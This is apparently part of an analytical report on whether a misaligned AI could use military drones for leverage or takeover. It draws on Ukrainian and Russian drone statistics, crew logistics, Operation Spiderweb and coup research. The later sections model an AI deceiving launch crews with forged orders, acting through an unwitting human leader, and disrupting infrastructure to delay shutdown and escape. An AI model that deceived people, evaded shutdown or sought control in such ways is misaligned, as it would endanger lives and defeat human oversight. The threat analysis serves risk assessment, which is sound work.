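| Ukrainian one-use drones | 30–35% normally, nearly 50% in one unit | An officer's estimate, in 112.ua | No records given, and the officer is praising his own unit |
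| Russian Shahed-type drones, March to May 2025 | 12.5% | Institute for Science and International Security, 999 hits from 7,974 drones | The total probably includes decoys |
| Ukrainian long-range drones against well-defended targets | 7–10% | RUSI, in Euromaidan Press, about 10 arrivals from 100–150 drones | A typical salvo, not a count, and arriving often does little damage |

Counting decoys greatly lowers the Shahed figure. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). If strike drones made up the same share of launches that spring, and no decoy counted as a hit, about 21% of the strike drones got through. The lower figure applies to everything a force has to launch, and the higher one to armed drones alone.

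Long-range drones also do less damage per hit than their size suggests. RUSI says that they carry less explosive so that they can carry more fuel, and that the defender can often repair the damage quickly.

Hit rates also change as defences adapt. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a Ukrainian long-range drone that apparently surprised Russian air defences in late 2024. Its success rate then fell steeply over a long period before showing signs of recovery. In 2025, UNITED24 Media reported that Russian drone strikes had tripled in effectiveness. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, attributed this partly to larger salvos, which overwhelm the defences. The estimate for one platform treats its hit rate as fixed, but a drone that attacks alongside 700 others may be more likely to hit its target than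 one that attacks alone.

A surprise attack on a city at peace might do better still, because the city would have few jammers. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the flights by Jajcay's team, friendly jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%. If all those drones had hit their targets instead, the hit rate would have been 90%. Each drone would still have averaged only 0.55 targets, given the same faults and duds.

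### Checking the rates against national totals

Ukraine's monthly totals roughly match the rates that Jajcay and the officer give. In February 2026, Ukrainian drones flew 293,800 combat missions (Militarnyi, *Syrskyi*) and struck 105,200 targets (Kohanets, *Ukrainian Drones Hit 105,200 Russian Targets in February, 4200 Enemy Pilot Positions*), or 36 targets per 100 missions. In March, they flew more than 11,000 missions a day and struck more than 150,000 verified targets (UNN), or about 44 per 100. The comparison is imprecise because some missions may have been flown for purposes other than attack, and a reusable drone can hit several targets on one mission.

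Production figures give a lower ratio. Zimo's *Ukrajina se gotovo ekskluzivno prebacila na dronove* reports that Ukrainian drones hit nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 and that estimates of production ran as high as 4.5 million, though the true number is unpublished. On the highest estimate, Ukraine made five or six drones for every target hit. Some of those drones were still in storage at the end of the year and others were for reconnaissance, so the attack drones that were launched hit targets at least this often.

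The casualty figures are a reason to doubt the recent reported growth in targets struck. ArmyInform's *In January, drone units eliminated more occupiers than Russia managed to recruit* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones struck 66,200 targets in January 2026 and put about 29,700 Russian soldiers out of action. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone output grew 12.7% month-on-month, but chief commander says don’t relax* (2026) puts the count for May at nearly 180,000 targets. The defence minister's figure for soldiers killed or seriously wounded in May was 31,530, according to Censor.NET's *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026). The number of targets had nearly tripled since January, while casualties had risen by about 6%. Either the drones were hitting far more equipment, or the rules for counting a target had loosened.

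Ukrainian units have an incentive to count generously because they earn points for every confirmed hit and exchange them for drones and other equipment. Confirmation limits false claims, but a unit can still collect points by choosing easy targets. Requiring proof can also make the count too low. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones now destroy Russian troops faster than Putin can replace them* reports more than 33,000 Russian casualties for December 2025, counting only those confirmed on video. Drones flew about 339,000 missions that month, or about ten missions on average for each confirmed casualty.

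Officials and analysts often cite the share of all strikes or casualties that drones cause, but a high share does not show that most drones hit their targets. An army that launches hundreds of thousands of drones a month can cause most of the casualties with them even if they usually fail. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, giving 95% for battlefield strikes. The Institute for the Study of War relays a claim that FPV drones caused 70% of injuries near the city of Pokrovsk, based on data from one unnamed medical facility. Jajcay thinks that drones as a whole probably cause 60–70% of casualties.

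### Ukraine's trials of autonomous guidance

Terminal autonomy should raise the hit rate because jamming the radio link can't stop a drone that no longer needs it. One Ukrainian guidance module, the TFL-1, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, and its first ten test launches all hit, according to RBC-Ukraine. UNITED24 Media puts the price of an FPV drone with the module at $448, only slightly more than an ordinary one. But ten launches is a very small sample, and jamming can still bring down a drone before it locks on.

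The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a later, larger test, which the ministry ran in 2026 with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Seven companies entered multirotor drones that could carry at least 2 kg. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for procurement. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reports that this was the first test of the technology on such a scale under a single scenario.

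The ministry gives no overall hit rate, but the rules imply a minimum. Six teams scored at least two hits each, for a total of at least 12, and seven teams had up to three attempts each, for a total of at most 21, so at least 57% of the attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that the guidance works against a moving vehicle, but weaker evidence about combat, since neither account mentions jamming, smoke, decoys or return fire.

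The ministry also says successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, a claim Defense Daily repeats, but it gives no starting figure. If these strikes rose from 100 a month to 1,000, they would account for under 1% of the targets Ukraine counted in May. If they rose from 5,000 to 50,000, they would account for more than a quarter. The claim also doesn't show that the guided drones hit more often, because it counts successful strikes and not launches. Some of the growth may come from the points system, since UNITED24 Media reports that crews earn extra points for using the upgraded drones.

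### What a better hit rate changes

Suppose terminal autonomy raises the hit rate of a one-use drone from 20% to 60%. The drone carries one munition with a 90% chance of working, and each hit destroys one target. Before the upgrade, the drone destroys 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18 targets on average. After the upgrade, it destroys 0.54. The average triples but stays below one target, and even perfect guidance could not raise it above 0.9.

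The gain matters more for a fleet. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) cites an estimate that a Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month. With 500 drones, the upgrade would raise the number of targets destroyed from 90 to 270. Tripling the number of drones would do the same but take far more work by launch crews. Better guidance therefore supports the second premise less than it first appears to, because it triples the damage produced by each crew's work.

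For a 90% chance of at least one working hit on a particular target, an attacker would need 12 drones before the upgrade and 3 after it. This holds only if the drones fail independently, because a shared fault could make all of them miss.

Guidance can triple the effect only where the hit rate starts low, so an assessor should not assume that gain in every case. Jajcay's team already hit on 53% of its flights, so even perfect guidance could not have doubled its rate. Software also does nothing for a dud warhead or a drone that will not take off.

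### Payloads that do more harm than their size suggests

The examples so far have assumed one target per hit. A drone carrying something that could kill thousands of people would be dangerous even with a low hit rate and a single munition. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, raise this objection to their own view that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They accept that counting platforms could mislead, since one platform might kill dozens or thousands depending on what it delivers and where. They reply that such payloads would then become the scarce item. A force with 1,000 drones and ten such payloads can make only ten such attacks.

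The reply is correct as arithmetic, but its force depends on how scarce the payload is. Maas and colleagues note that other weapons of mass destruction may rely more on globally controlled resources, such as fissile materials or toxins. Where those controls hold, they limit the AI far more than a drone's range or hit rate does. An AI that had got past them would already have a very dangerous weapon, and the drone would be just one way to deliver it. They also describe the combination of drones with such payloads as under-explored, and say the risk depends on how potent the delivered agent is. An assessor should therefore treat an unusual payload as a separate question about who can make, store and release it, and should not assume a large number of targets per hit merely because a drone could carry it.

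Their reply also leaves out the half of the objection that concerned the location of an attack rather than the weapon. Ordinary explosives are not scarce, and they can do great harm in the wrong place. RUSI's analysis of Ukraine's long-range strikes allows that a small payload can set off cascading damage at some facilities, so the number of targets destroyed per hit depends partly on what is next to the target.

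## Counting the people needed to launch, arm and resupply

The third premise is that people must launch each platform and then refuel, rearm or replace it. This is true of the drones now used in combat in Ukraine, and the work takes more people than footage of the strikes suggests. An assessor also has to ask which parts of the work still need a person, and whether the people doing it would realise that an AI was using them.

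### One mission, step by step

People do nearly all the work of preparing drones and moving them to launch sites by hand. Soldiers often rework an FPV drone before they use it. ILDU's *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions* describes engineers in an international legion of Ukraine's army who test, modify and reprogram each delivery, then sort the drones by size and radio frequency. Larger drones travel by truck, often in pieces. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine’s drone forces targeting Russia’s battlefield rear* describes soldiers who unpacked theirs from crates in a corn field and assembled them there. K-2, a Ukrainian drone brigade, drives its midrange drones from an assembly point to hidden launch sites, according to Associated Press' *Ukrainian midrange drones reshape the battlefield by targeting Russian supply lines* (2026).

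Somebody then charges the battery or fills the tank, and somebody fits the warhead. FPV teams leave the warhead to a specialist. Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025) reports that K-2 calls this person a spotter and trains one from scratch in two weeks. The job would be hard to automate because the parts don't always match, and a robot built to fit one warhead to one airframe would probably stop when they didn't. In Ukrainska Pravda's *They set targets deep inside Russia on fire* (2025), an officer who helped found Ukraine's 14th Regiment, which launches long-range drones, says that sometimes the warhead doesn't fit or the lid won't shut, and the crew has to adjust it.

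Loading the mission data takes little physical work. In the corn field, a soldier used a laptop to give each drone its target. The commander of a unit that launches FP-1 drones told a reporter from the German newspaper BILD that planning and preparing an operation was harder than launching it, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Part of that planning is choosing routes and timings, which an AI could do much more easily than it could lift a drone onto a catapult.

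Launch methods vary, but crews have become much faster at all of them. In 2022 the soldiers who later formed the 14th Regiment could struggle all night to launch five small drones. By 2025 the regiment was launching Liutyi long-range drones one after another from a runway. Service teams checked each drone's engine and warhead, and a driver and an operator followed it in a car to control its take-off. NPR's *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (2026) describes a team that launched at least ten long-range drones in about two hours. The team's commander said setting up used to take half a day. Each crew can therefore launch far more drones than before, but no machine has replaced the crew.

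Only some drones need a pilot after launch. K-2's pilots sit in an office more than 200 km from the launch site, where they take control of a drone and may fly it for four hours. A soldier told BILD that the FP-1 flies a programmed mission with nobody steering it.

Only platforms that come back need recovery and reloading. A bomber needs new munitions and a fresh or recharged battery between trips. Relay drones need someone to recover them, change their batteries and launch them again. All types need repair and updating. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, by guest author Richard Drake, cites an estimate that a drone's software, sensors and radios need updates every six to twelve weeks to keep up with the enemy's countermeasures. An AI could write the software, but somebody would have to fit the new radios.

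### Crew sizes

An FPV team has at least three people, according to RSI Europe, a company that trains such teams. The pilot flies the drone. The navigator watches the video, gives directions and leads the team. The explosives engineer mounts the payload, often in the open, which makes this the most dangerous job of the three. A team that uses a relay drone adds a second pilot, and a team that moves around adds a driver. The team also depends on a reconnaissance crew of two or three to find targets, so each strike takes five to eight people. Liudvikas Jaškūnas, an analyst at RSI Europe, says smaller teams are possible but work more slowly and make more mistakes.

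Units that launch one-way attack drones are more secretive. The 14th Regiment's commanders avoided giving Ukrainska Pravda precise answers about its scale. The best clue to a crew's size comes from The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*. Its reporter watched soldiers assemble several Zozulia drones, each the size of a small car, by the light of "a dozen headlamps", then arm them, calibrate the navigation and lift them onto a catapult. Judging by the headlamps, about twelve people at the launch site is a reasonable working figure, though it rests on a reporter's description of one crew. It excludes the pilots, who worked elsewhere over a satellite link.

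Drake gives a figure of up to 150–200 people for each large reusable aircraft, including the maintenance, piloting and targeting crews needed for sustained operations. Launching one aircraft that is already fuelled and armed would take far fewer, so an assessor should use the large figure for a campaign of weeks and a much smaller one for a single attack.

Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* estimates that about 80,000 people work in Ukraine's drone programme, of whom 25,000 to 40,000 are active combat pilots. That leaves roughly one to two other people for every pilot. Ukraine reported nearly 294,000 missions for February 2026, or fewer than four for each person in the programme. Some elite units do far better. K-2 told Associated Press that it launched 800 midrange drones in May and hit 650 targets. That averages 80 launches for each of its ten drone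 crews, though a separate unit did the launching.

### What software took over in 2026

The clearest gains came in piloting. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that lets one operator run a group of cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month.

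The result is relevant to the third premise because the battalion was automating resupply itself. But the ministry does not give the initial number of deliveries or the number of people involved, and the battalion may also have received more drones. The ministry also does not describe any change in how soldiers pack the cargo or replace the batteries. If they still do this by hand, twice as many deliveries require twice as much loading.

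Combat units have made a similar change. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, assigns up to five bombers to one pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. The targets lie 35 to 60 km away, and a bomber takes more than 25 minutes to fly each way. The pilot now connects only for the few minutes needed to line up each strike. But five bombers still need five loads of munitions before every raid, so the soldiers who load them become the bottleneck.

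Automating the launch has proved harder. In the same article, Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade warns that automated launch from ground robots causes technical problems and takes more people. A new machine needs its own operators and mechanics, at least at first, so buying launching robots does not necessarily mean that a force has cut its crews.

AI-controlled ground vehicles have progressed more slowly than headlines suggest. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2 December 2026) reported a mission by TerMIT ground vehicles fitted with AI navigation modules. Their manufacturer, TENCORE, calls it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. Ukraine's Achilles brigade carried out the mission in late August, and the route took 17 hours. The module looks for a path or the tracks of other vehicles, and assesses from an obstacle's size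 and type whether the vehicle can get past.

TENCORE is still working on vehicles that can keep moving without operator input, communications or satellite navigation, and says most of the missions its customers have requested need this ability. The August vehicles therefore probably depended on an operator for at least part of the route. The TerMIT can already unload its cargo automatically, though no customer has asked for it to do this while out of contact. A vehicle like this could bring munitions to a launch site without a driver, but people would still have to load it and fit the munitions to the drones.

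Docking stations are most advanced in civilian work, where police forces and companies use boxes that open, launch a small camera drone and recharge it when it returns. The box replaces the crew for most flights, but a technician still has to install and service it. An armed version would also have to load explosives each time the drone returned without them.

Militaries already use container launchers, and the Harpy has long flown from sealed canisters on trucks. People still have to do most of the work of preparing a weapon stored in a canister, but, as with waiting mode, they can finish it long before the attack. Many newer weapons still use simpler launch methods. The United States announced its first squadron of one-way attack drones in CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). The squadron's LUCAS drones can take off by catapult, with rocket assistance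 or from vehicles, and one has flown from a warship, Janes reports.

### Human actions behind 100 launches

A large force could realistically launch a hundred drones in a day. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that a new Russian site near Millerovo could launch that many jet-powered drones daily, according to UA.News' *Russia has set up a new launch site for Shahid rockets*. The article lists trained crews, along with drones, fuel and munitions, among the things that could limit the number. Militarnyi's *CNN Follows Ukrainian Liutyi Drone Operations Against Russian Ammo Hub in Kotluban* describes a Ukrainian unit that prepared to launch more than 100 drones in one night.

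Suppose ten trucks, each carrying ten one-way attack drones, drive to ten launch sites. Each step a person completes counts as one action, whether it covers one drone or a whole truckload. The table compares a crew that does everything by hand with two degrees of automation. In the middle column, software sends mission data to ten drones at once and terminal autonomy replaces the pilots. The last column adds containers that each hold ten drones that are already armed.

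| Step | By hand | With software | With software and containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving the drones to the site | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Assembly | 100 | 100 | 100, done earlier |
| Fuelling | 100 | 100 | 100, done earlier |
| Fitting the warhead | 100 | 100 | 100, done earlier |
| Checking the drone | 100 | 100 | 100, done earlier |
| Placing it on or in the launcher | 100 | 100 | 100, done earlier |
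| Loading mission data | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Launching | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Guiding it to the target | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 810 | 620 | 530 |
| On the day of the attack | 810 | 620 | 30 |

Software removes less than a quarter of the actions, because most of them involve handling objects. If pilots still took over each drone for its last few minutes, as Lasar's Group pilots do, the middle total would be 720. Assigning one pilot to every five drones would cut the number of pilots from 100 to 20, but a pilot would still have to take over each drone separately.

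Containers reduce the total only slightly further, but they cut the actions needed on the day of the attack from 620 to 30. An AI that controlled the command software might do 20 of those itself by sending the mission data and the launch orders. That would leave the ten truck journeys, and if the trucks were already in place, nobody would need to do anything that day. The total therefore matters less to an assessor than the number of actions that remain after the AI's intentions could become apparent.

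Ten sites with crews of twelve would need 120 people and, at the pace NPR describes, could launch all 100 drones in about two hours. A single crew would need about 20 hours, which would give defenders much longer to react. An AI that had to deceive its crews would therefore have to choose between deceiving 120 people for about two hours and deceiving twelve for about 20.

### A crew that knows and refuses

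Whether these people restrain an AI depends on their knowing that it gives the orders. If they know and refuse to help, the third premise holds. Nobody fits the next warhead or fills the next tank, and the AI has only the platforms that people have already armed. An FPV team stops working if its explosives engineer leaves, since no one else may know how to arm the drone safely. Crews can also unload munitions and drain tanks.

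This protection is firm only if the crews learn of the danger at about the same time, because one team's refusal does not stop the other nine. Some people might also work for the AI knowingly, for money or under threat. They would not need long training, since K-2 trains beginners as spotters in two weeks and novices become competent pilots in one to two months, according to Kyiv Post. But an AI that had to recruit and train crews openly would lose the surprise that a first attack depends on, and its opponents could use that time to disable the weapons.

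### A crew that believes its orders

Launching weapons is a crew's ordinary work, so a deceived crew may see no reason to stop. K-2's launch soldiers work more than 200 km from the pilots, who take control after take-off. A soldier who loads coordinates from a laptop sees the same kind of numbers whether a general or an AI chose them. People may not realise they are taking part in an attack at all, as reportedly happened to the truck drivers in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian airbases.

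Secrecy can make deception easier. Before the FP-1 mission that BILD followed, everyone had to switch off and hand in their phones because the soldiers feared that Russia would locate the group. The same rule keeps a soldier from calling someone to check a strange order.

The chance that somebody notices depends on how independently people judge the order. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of seeing through it. If 120 people judge independently, the chance that at least one sees through it is 1 − 0.95^120, or more than 99%. With only the ten truck drivers, it is about 40%. But the crews would probably all see the same order, from the same system, with the same explanation. If it convinced one person, it might convince nearly all, and the chance would be much closer to 5% however many people took part. Whoever did notice would also have to reach the other sites in time.

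Deception would be harder to repeat. Push, a soldier in the unit that NPR visited, says the crew can see the results of its work every day. If a crew saw that it had hit a power station in its own country, it would presumably refuse the next order. An AI might therefore get one night of launches from a deceived crew, enough for a single mass attack but not for months of coercion. Deception would probably work better in wartime. Push launches drones practically every night, whereas a peacetime crew would find an order to launch live weapons unusual.

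All this is inference from how crews work, since no AI is known to have tricked a launch crew into an attack. An assessor can still test it by asking whether the crew could tell a forged order from a real one, and whom the crew could ask to confirm it.

### A crew that machines have replaced

Once machines do all the work, nobody is left at the launch site to refuse, and the third premise fails for as long as supplies last. No force described here has reached that point with armed drones. Software can plan routes and guide a drone to its target, and a ground vehicle can carry and unload cargo. But people still do most of the work between these stages, such as moving munitions from the vehicle to the drone, so a force could automate each stage and still need a dozen people at the launch site.

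Even with full automation, the AI would depend on people elsewhere to repair the drones and loaders and on factories to replace one-way drones. Losing that support would take longer to have an effect than a crew's refusal. A fleet with full magazines and working loaders could fight for days before a lack of mechanics made any difference, and that may be all the time the AI needs.

### Why fuel is the firmer limit

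The need for people is easier to get around than the need for fuel. An AI can deceive people, pay them or replace them with machines, but none of this makes a drone fly farther than its energy allows. Automation has also been reducing the number of people per drone faster than engineers have been improving batteries. Route-planning software let Lasar's Group go from one pilot per bomber to one for every five, while the newer Switchblade 600 gained only about 20% in endurance.

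However, fuel is a firm limit only within a single flight. Between flights, somebody has to refuel or recharge the drone, and an AI that can deceive a crew into fitting warheads can also deceive it into doing this. Over a long campaign, the fuel limit therefore depends partly on whether the crew keeps cooperating. Even if the depot is full, a crew that has learned the truth can leave every drone in it on the ground.

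## When a few platforms could matter

The strongest objection to judging leverage by fuel, munitions and crews is that they limit how many targets a force can hit but not how much each target matters. Twelve drones that each destroy a truck make little difference to an army, but the same number could make a great deal of difference by killing a government's leaders, blacking out a city or convincing one nuclear power that another has attacked it.

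Weighing this objection requires distinguishing disruption from control. Disruption stops people from doing something for a time, while control means deciding what they do next, or at least making sure they can never undo what has happened. A takeover needs control, which an attack can fail to produce even if it causes enormous disruption. For each kind of attack, it helps to ask whether the damage would give the AI control, whether the AI could repeat the threat, whether it would need human allies, and how people would respond.

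### Operation Spiderweb

The best evidence for the objection is Operation Spiderweb. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers parked at air bases deep inside Russia, one of them 4,300 km from Ukraine. Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and launched them from hidden compartments in cargo trucks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The drones attacked four bases. A truck bound for a fifth caught fire before its drones could take off, and the driver died. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation used 117 drones and took about 18 months from the start of planning, according to The Express Tribune's *Untangling the Spider’s Web of Ukraine*.

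People did most of the work in those 18 months. Agents brought the drones into Russia in parts, assembled them there, hid them in what looked like ordinary freight and hired local drivers to deliver it. The agents reportedly left before the attack. The drivers seem not to have known what they were carrying. Russia charged the four surviving drivers with terrorism, but a Moscow court released them in September 2026 for lack of evidence that they had taken part. On the day of the attack, Ukraine needed only the drivers and the remote pilots, one for each drone according to Zelensky.

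Software played a smaller part. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that the drones navigated with ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that kept them on their paths when pilots briefly lost the signal. An autopilot can do this without recognising anything. The evidence that the drones could also recognise aircraft is weaker. Chatham House cites reports that Ukraine trained an AI system on old Russian planes in a museum, but The Express Tribune says only that the drones "may" have carried such software. CEPA's *The Spider's Web Still Needs Humans* attributes the success to ingenuity and meticulous planning as well as cheap technology. Spiderweb therefore shows how much a small number of drones can achieve, though it is a poor example of autonomous attack.

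Estimates of the damage vary widely. Those in the table come from the SBU's statement in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,195*, a NATO official in Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025), US officials in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), and independent analysts in The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*.

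| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit or damaged | Aircraft destroyed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBU, in Ukraine Crisis Media Center | 41 | Not given separately | The attacker's own claim |
| NATO official, in Meduza | 40 | At least 10–13 | Western intelligence |
| US officials, in Reuters | Up to 20 | About 10 | US assessment |
| CyberBoroshno, in The Insider | 22, possibly 23 | Not given separately | Drone video |
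| Dnipro Osint, in The Insider | Not given separately | 15, including critically damaged aircraft | Satellite images |
| Militarnyi, in The Insider | Not given separately | 13 | Two bases only |

Most of the disagreement is about how many aircraft the drones damaged. Estimates of how many they destroyed all lie between 10 and 15. The Insider suggests that some drones may have failed to explode or may have hit without starting a fire, leaving damage too small for satellite images to show. Zelensky repeated the figure of 41 on the first anniversary, in *Our Warriors Struck 15 Russian Oil Refineries* (President of Ukraine, 2026). The estimates of aircraft destroyed are a better guide to leverage, because a damaged aircraft may fly again. They imply that Ukraine used 8 to 12 drones for every aircraft it destroyed.

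That is a low rate per drone, but the aircraft were valuable. The SBU estimated the damage at $7 billion, DW reports, while Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire in two regions. The drones reportedly cost about $2,000 each, or $234,000 for all 117. Even if the SBU exaggerated the damage tenfold, it still came to about 3,000 times the cost of the drones. Russia stopped making these bombers decades ago and cannot replace them, so Ukraine did not have to strike again to make the loss last.

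### What the raid did not achieve

Spiderweb did not give Ukraine control over what Russia did next. According to StratNews Global's *Germany says Ukrainian strike damaged 10% of Russia’s strategic bombers*, Christian Freuding, the general who coordinated Germany's military aid to Ukraine, said that the raid had damaged about 10% of Russia's long-range bombers and that he expected no immediate reduction in Russian strikes. The SBU claimed to have hit 34% of a narrower category, the aircraft that carry strategic cruise missiles. Russia launched intensive strikes within a week. In May 2026, nearly a year after the raid, it sent 1,567 drones and 56 missiles against Ukraine in what was then its largest air attack of the war.

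Ukraine could not easily have repeated the raid either. Chatham House attributes much of its success to surprise, and Russia reportedly moved dozens of bombers to more remote bases afterwards. American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web upended traditional rules of war* (2025) describes such dispersal, along with building shelters and posting more guards, as the usual response to raids on parked aircraft. These measures are expensive and do not always work. During the Vietnam War, Viet Cong and North Vietnamese teams repeatedly broke into American air bases, even as the United States diverted thousands of soldiers to guard them.

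The same article describes an attack on airfields that did give the attacker control. In 1941, German paratroopers seized the airstrips on Crete, which denied them to the British and tipped the campaign for the whole island. Unlike a drone that explodes on a runway, the paratroopers could hold the airstrips and use them.

In *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare*, Horowitz calls this kind of low-cost precision strike accessible to almost any state or militant group. That is convincing for the drones, but less so for the secret network that got them into position, which a state intelligence service built. An AI might be very good at planning such an operation, but it would still need people to carry crates across a border, assemble the contents and keep the work secret for months.

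### Killing leaders and seizing power

Killing a government's leaders takes little force, but an AI would gain little from that alone. Most states have rules of succession, so the next person in line takes command of the same army and police and has a strong reason to use them to find the attacker. The AI would gain control only if soldiers and officials obeyed someone it had chosen.

Very small forces have carried out coups. Plotters only have to keep the rest of their own country's forces from intervening, whereas an army at war has to defeat the enemy's forces. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. It notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup, and cites cases with far fewer people: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana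 in 1981.

Forethought lists several reasons why other troops might stay in barracks. They may fear bloodshed, believe that the coup has popular support, not understand what is happening until it is too late, or do nothing out of inertia. The plotters may also have intimidated key officers. These reasons depend little on how much ammunition the plotters have, so the coup argument is a serious challenge to the premise that a takeover needs force that is either decisive at once or renewable.

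Advanced AI could make coups easier still. Plotters must now persuade human soldiers to join them, and Forethought says mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If fully autonomous machines replaced many of those soldiers, whoever controlled the machines would not need to persuade anyone. A hacker might also disable the units that would otherwise stop the coup. But Forethought is describing AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, together with robots that can do everything a soldier does, and a few FPV drones fall far short of that.

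The historical cases are also less encouraging for an AI than they look. All of them succeeded, whereas about half of the world's coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 failed. The Gabonese coup, which took place in February 1964 (not 1963, as Forethought says), lasted about two days before French troops put the president back in office. Jerry Rawlings, who led the Ghanaian coup, stayed in power until 2001, but he had already ruled Ghana briefly in 1979, and many soldiers and civil servants were willing to take his orders. Few people would knowingly take orders from an AI that had just killed their president. Ten drones also can't arrest a minister, occupy a broadcasting station or accept a surrender, as ten soldiers can.

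An AI could get round this by acting through a human leader. It would then need the drones for only an hour or so, and the leader's supporters would do everything that requires people. The leader would not have to know that the plan was the AI's. Forethought mostly discusses coups that humans direct, but it allows that someone might unwittingly use a misaligned AI and succeed for a while, until the AI seized power itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the research, thinks this is likely because a person who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. This version of the attack on leaders should worry an assessor most, and it depends far more on a human ally than on the drones.

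Without such an ally, the AI would have to keep threatening whoever took over. Surviving leaders would hide and travel separately, so each further killing would probably be harder than the last, although some officials might resign out of fear. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, a company's robots build an army of tiny drones that neutralise key officials, and thousands more then patrol the capital to suppress opposition. Because small drones spend most of their time recharging, keeping 1,000 in the air could take more than 5,000. Holding a city by force would take a lot of endurance, though seizing power might take very little.

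### Disrupting infrastructure

Damage to infrastructure has effects well beyond the site of the attack, because hospitals, water pumps, payment systems and telephones all need electricity, and most transport needs fuel. Ukraine's campaign inside Russia shows that drones can cause such damage. Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1311* (2025) reports a Ukrainian commander's claim in September 2025 that drones had struck 85 strategic targets in less than two months and contributed to a fuel crisis that affected Russian logistics at the front. Zelensky said in his anniversary address that Ukraine had also struck 15 refineries between January and May 2026.

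Both figures come from one side in the war. If they are roughly right, they show how much effort it takes to sustain pressure on Russia. Months after Ukraine's commander described a fuel crisis in Russia, Ukraine was still striking about three refineries a month and Russia had not stopped fighting.

Whether an AI would have to keep striking depends on how quickly people can repair the damage. Suppose that one successful strike takes ten drones and puts a facility out of action for ten days. Keeping it out of action for a year would take about 37 strikes and 370 drones, so the limits on munitions and launch crews would apply in full. If the repair took a year, one strike with ten drones would be enough, and those limits would hardly matter. Repair time therefore deserves as much attention in an assessment as the hit rate.

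Even a long blackout does not make anyone obey the attacker. Most people would repair what they could, guard what was left and look for whoever was responsible. The AI itself runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and network connections, so it could not safely damage the systems that keep it running, and a general collapse would hurt it as well as its opponents.

Disruption could still be enough if the AI only wants to delay the people trying to shut it down. If engineers need one day to find every copy of it, an attack that stops them from coordinating for two days may give the AI time to escape. It would not have to repeat the attack, and at first would need no human allies beyond whoever launched the drones. A few platforms could therefore matter a great deal, but only if the AI can use the time to make itself much harder to shut down.

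### Provoking a conflict between states

An AI that provoked a war would need very little force of its own, because the warring states would supply the rest, so its stock of munitions would be a very poor guide to the damage it could cause. In Sarajevo in 1914, one man with a pistol killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war.

Spiderweb created some risk of this kind, since the bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* describes Russia's responses to earlier attacks. When Ukraine struck radars that warn of nuclear launches in May 2024, a Russian deputy foreign minister said that the response could be "asymmetrical". When Ukraine struck targets in Russia with Western missiles that November, Russia fired a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile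 at Ukraine. CSIS thought that Russia might respond to Spiderweb with more nuclear threats, to make Western governments restrain Ukraine. After the raid, Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would retaliate, and Russia did so with conventional weapons.

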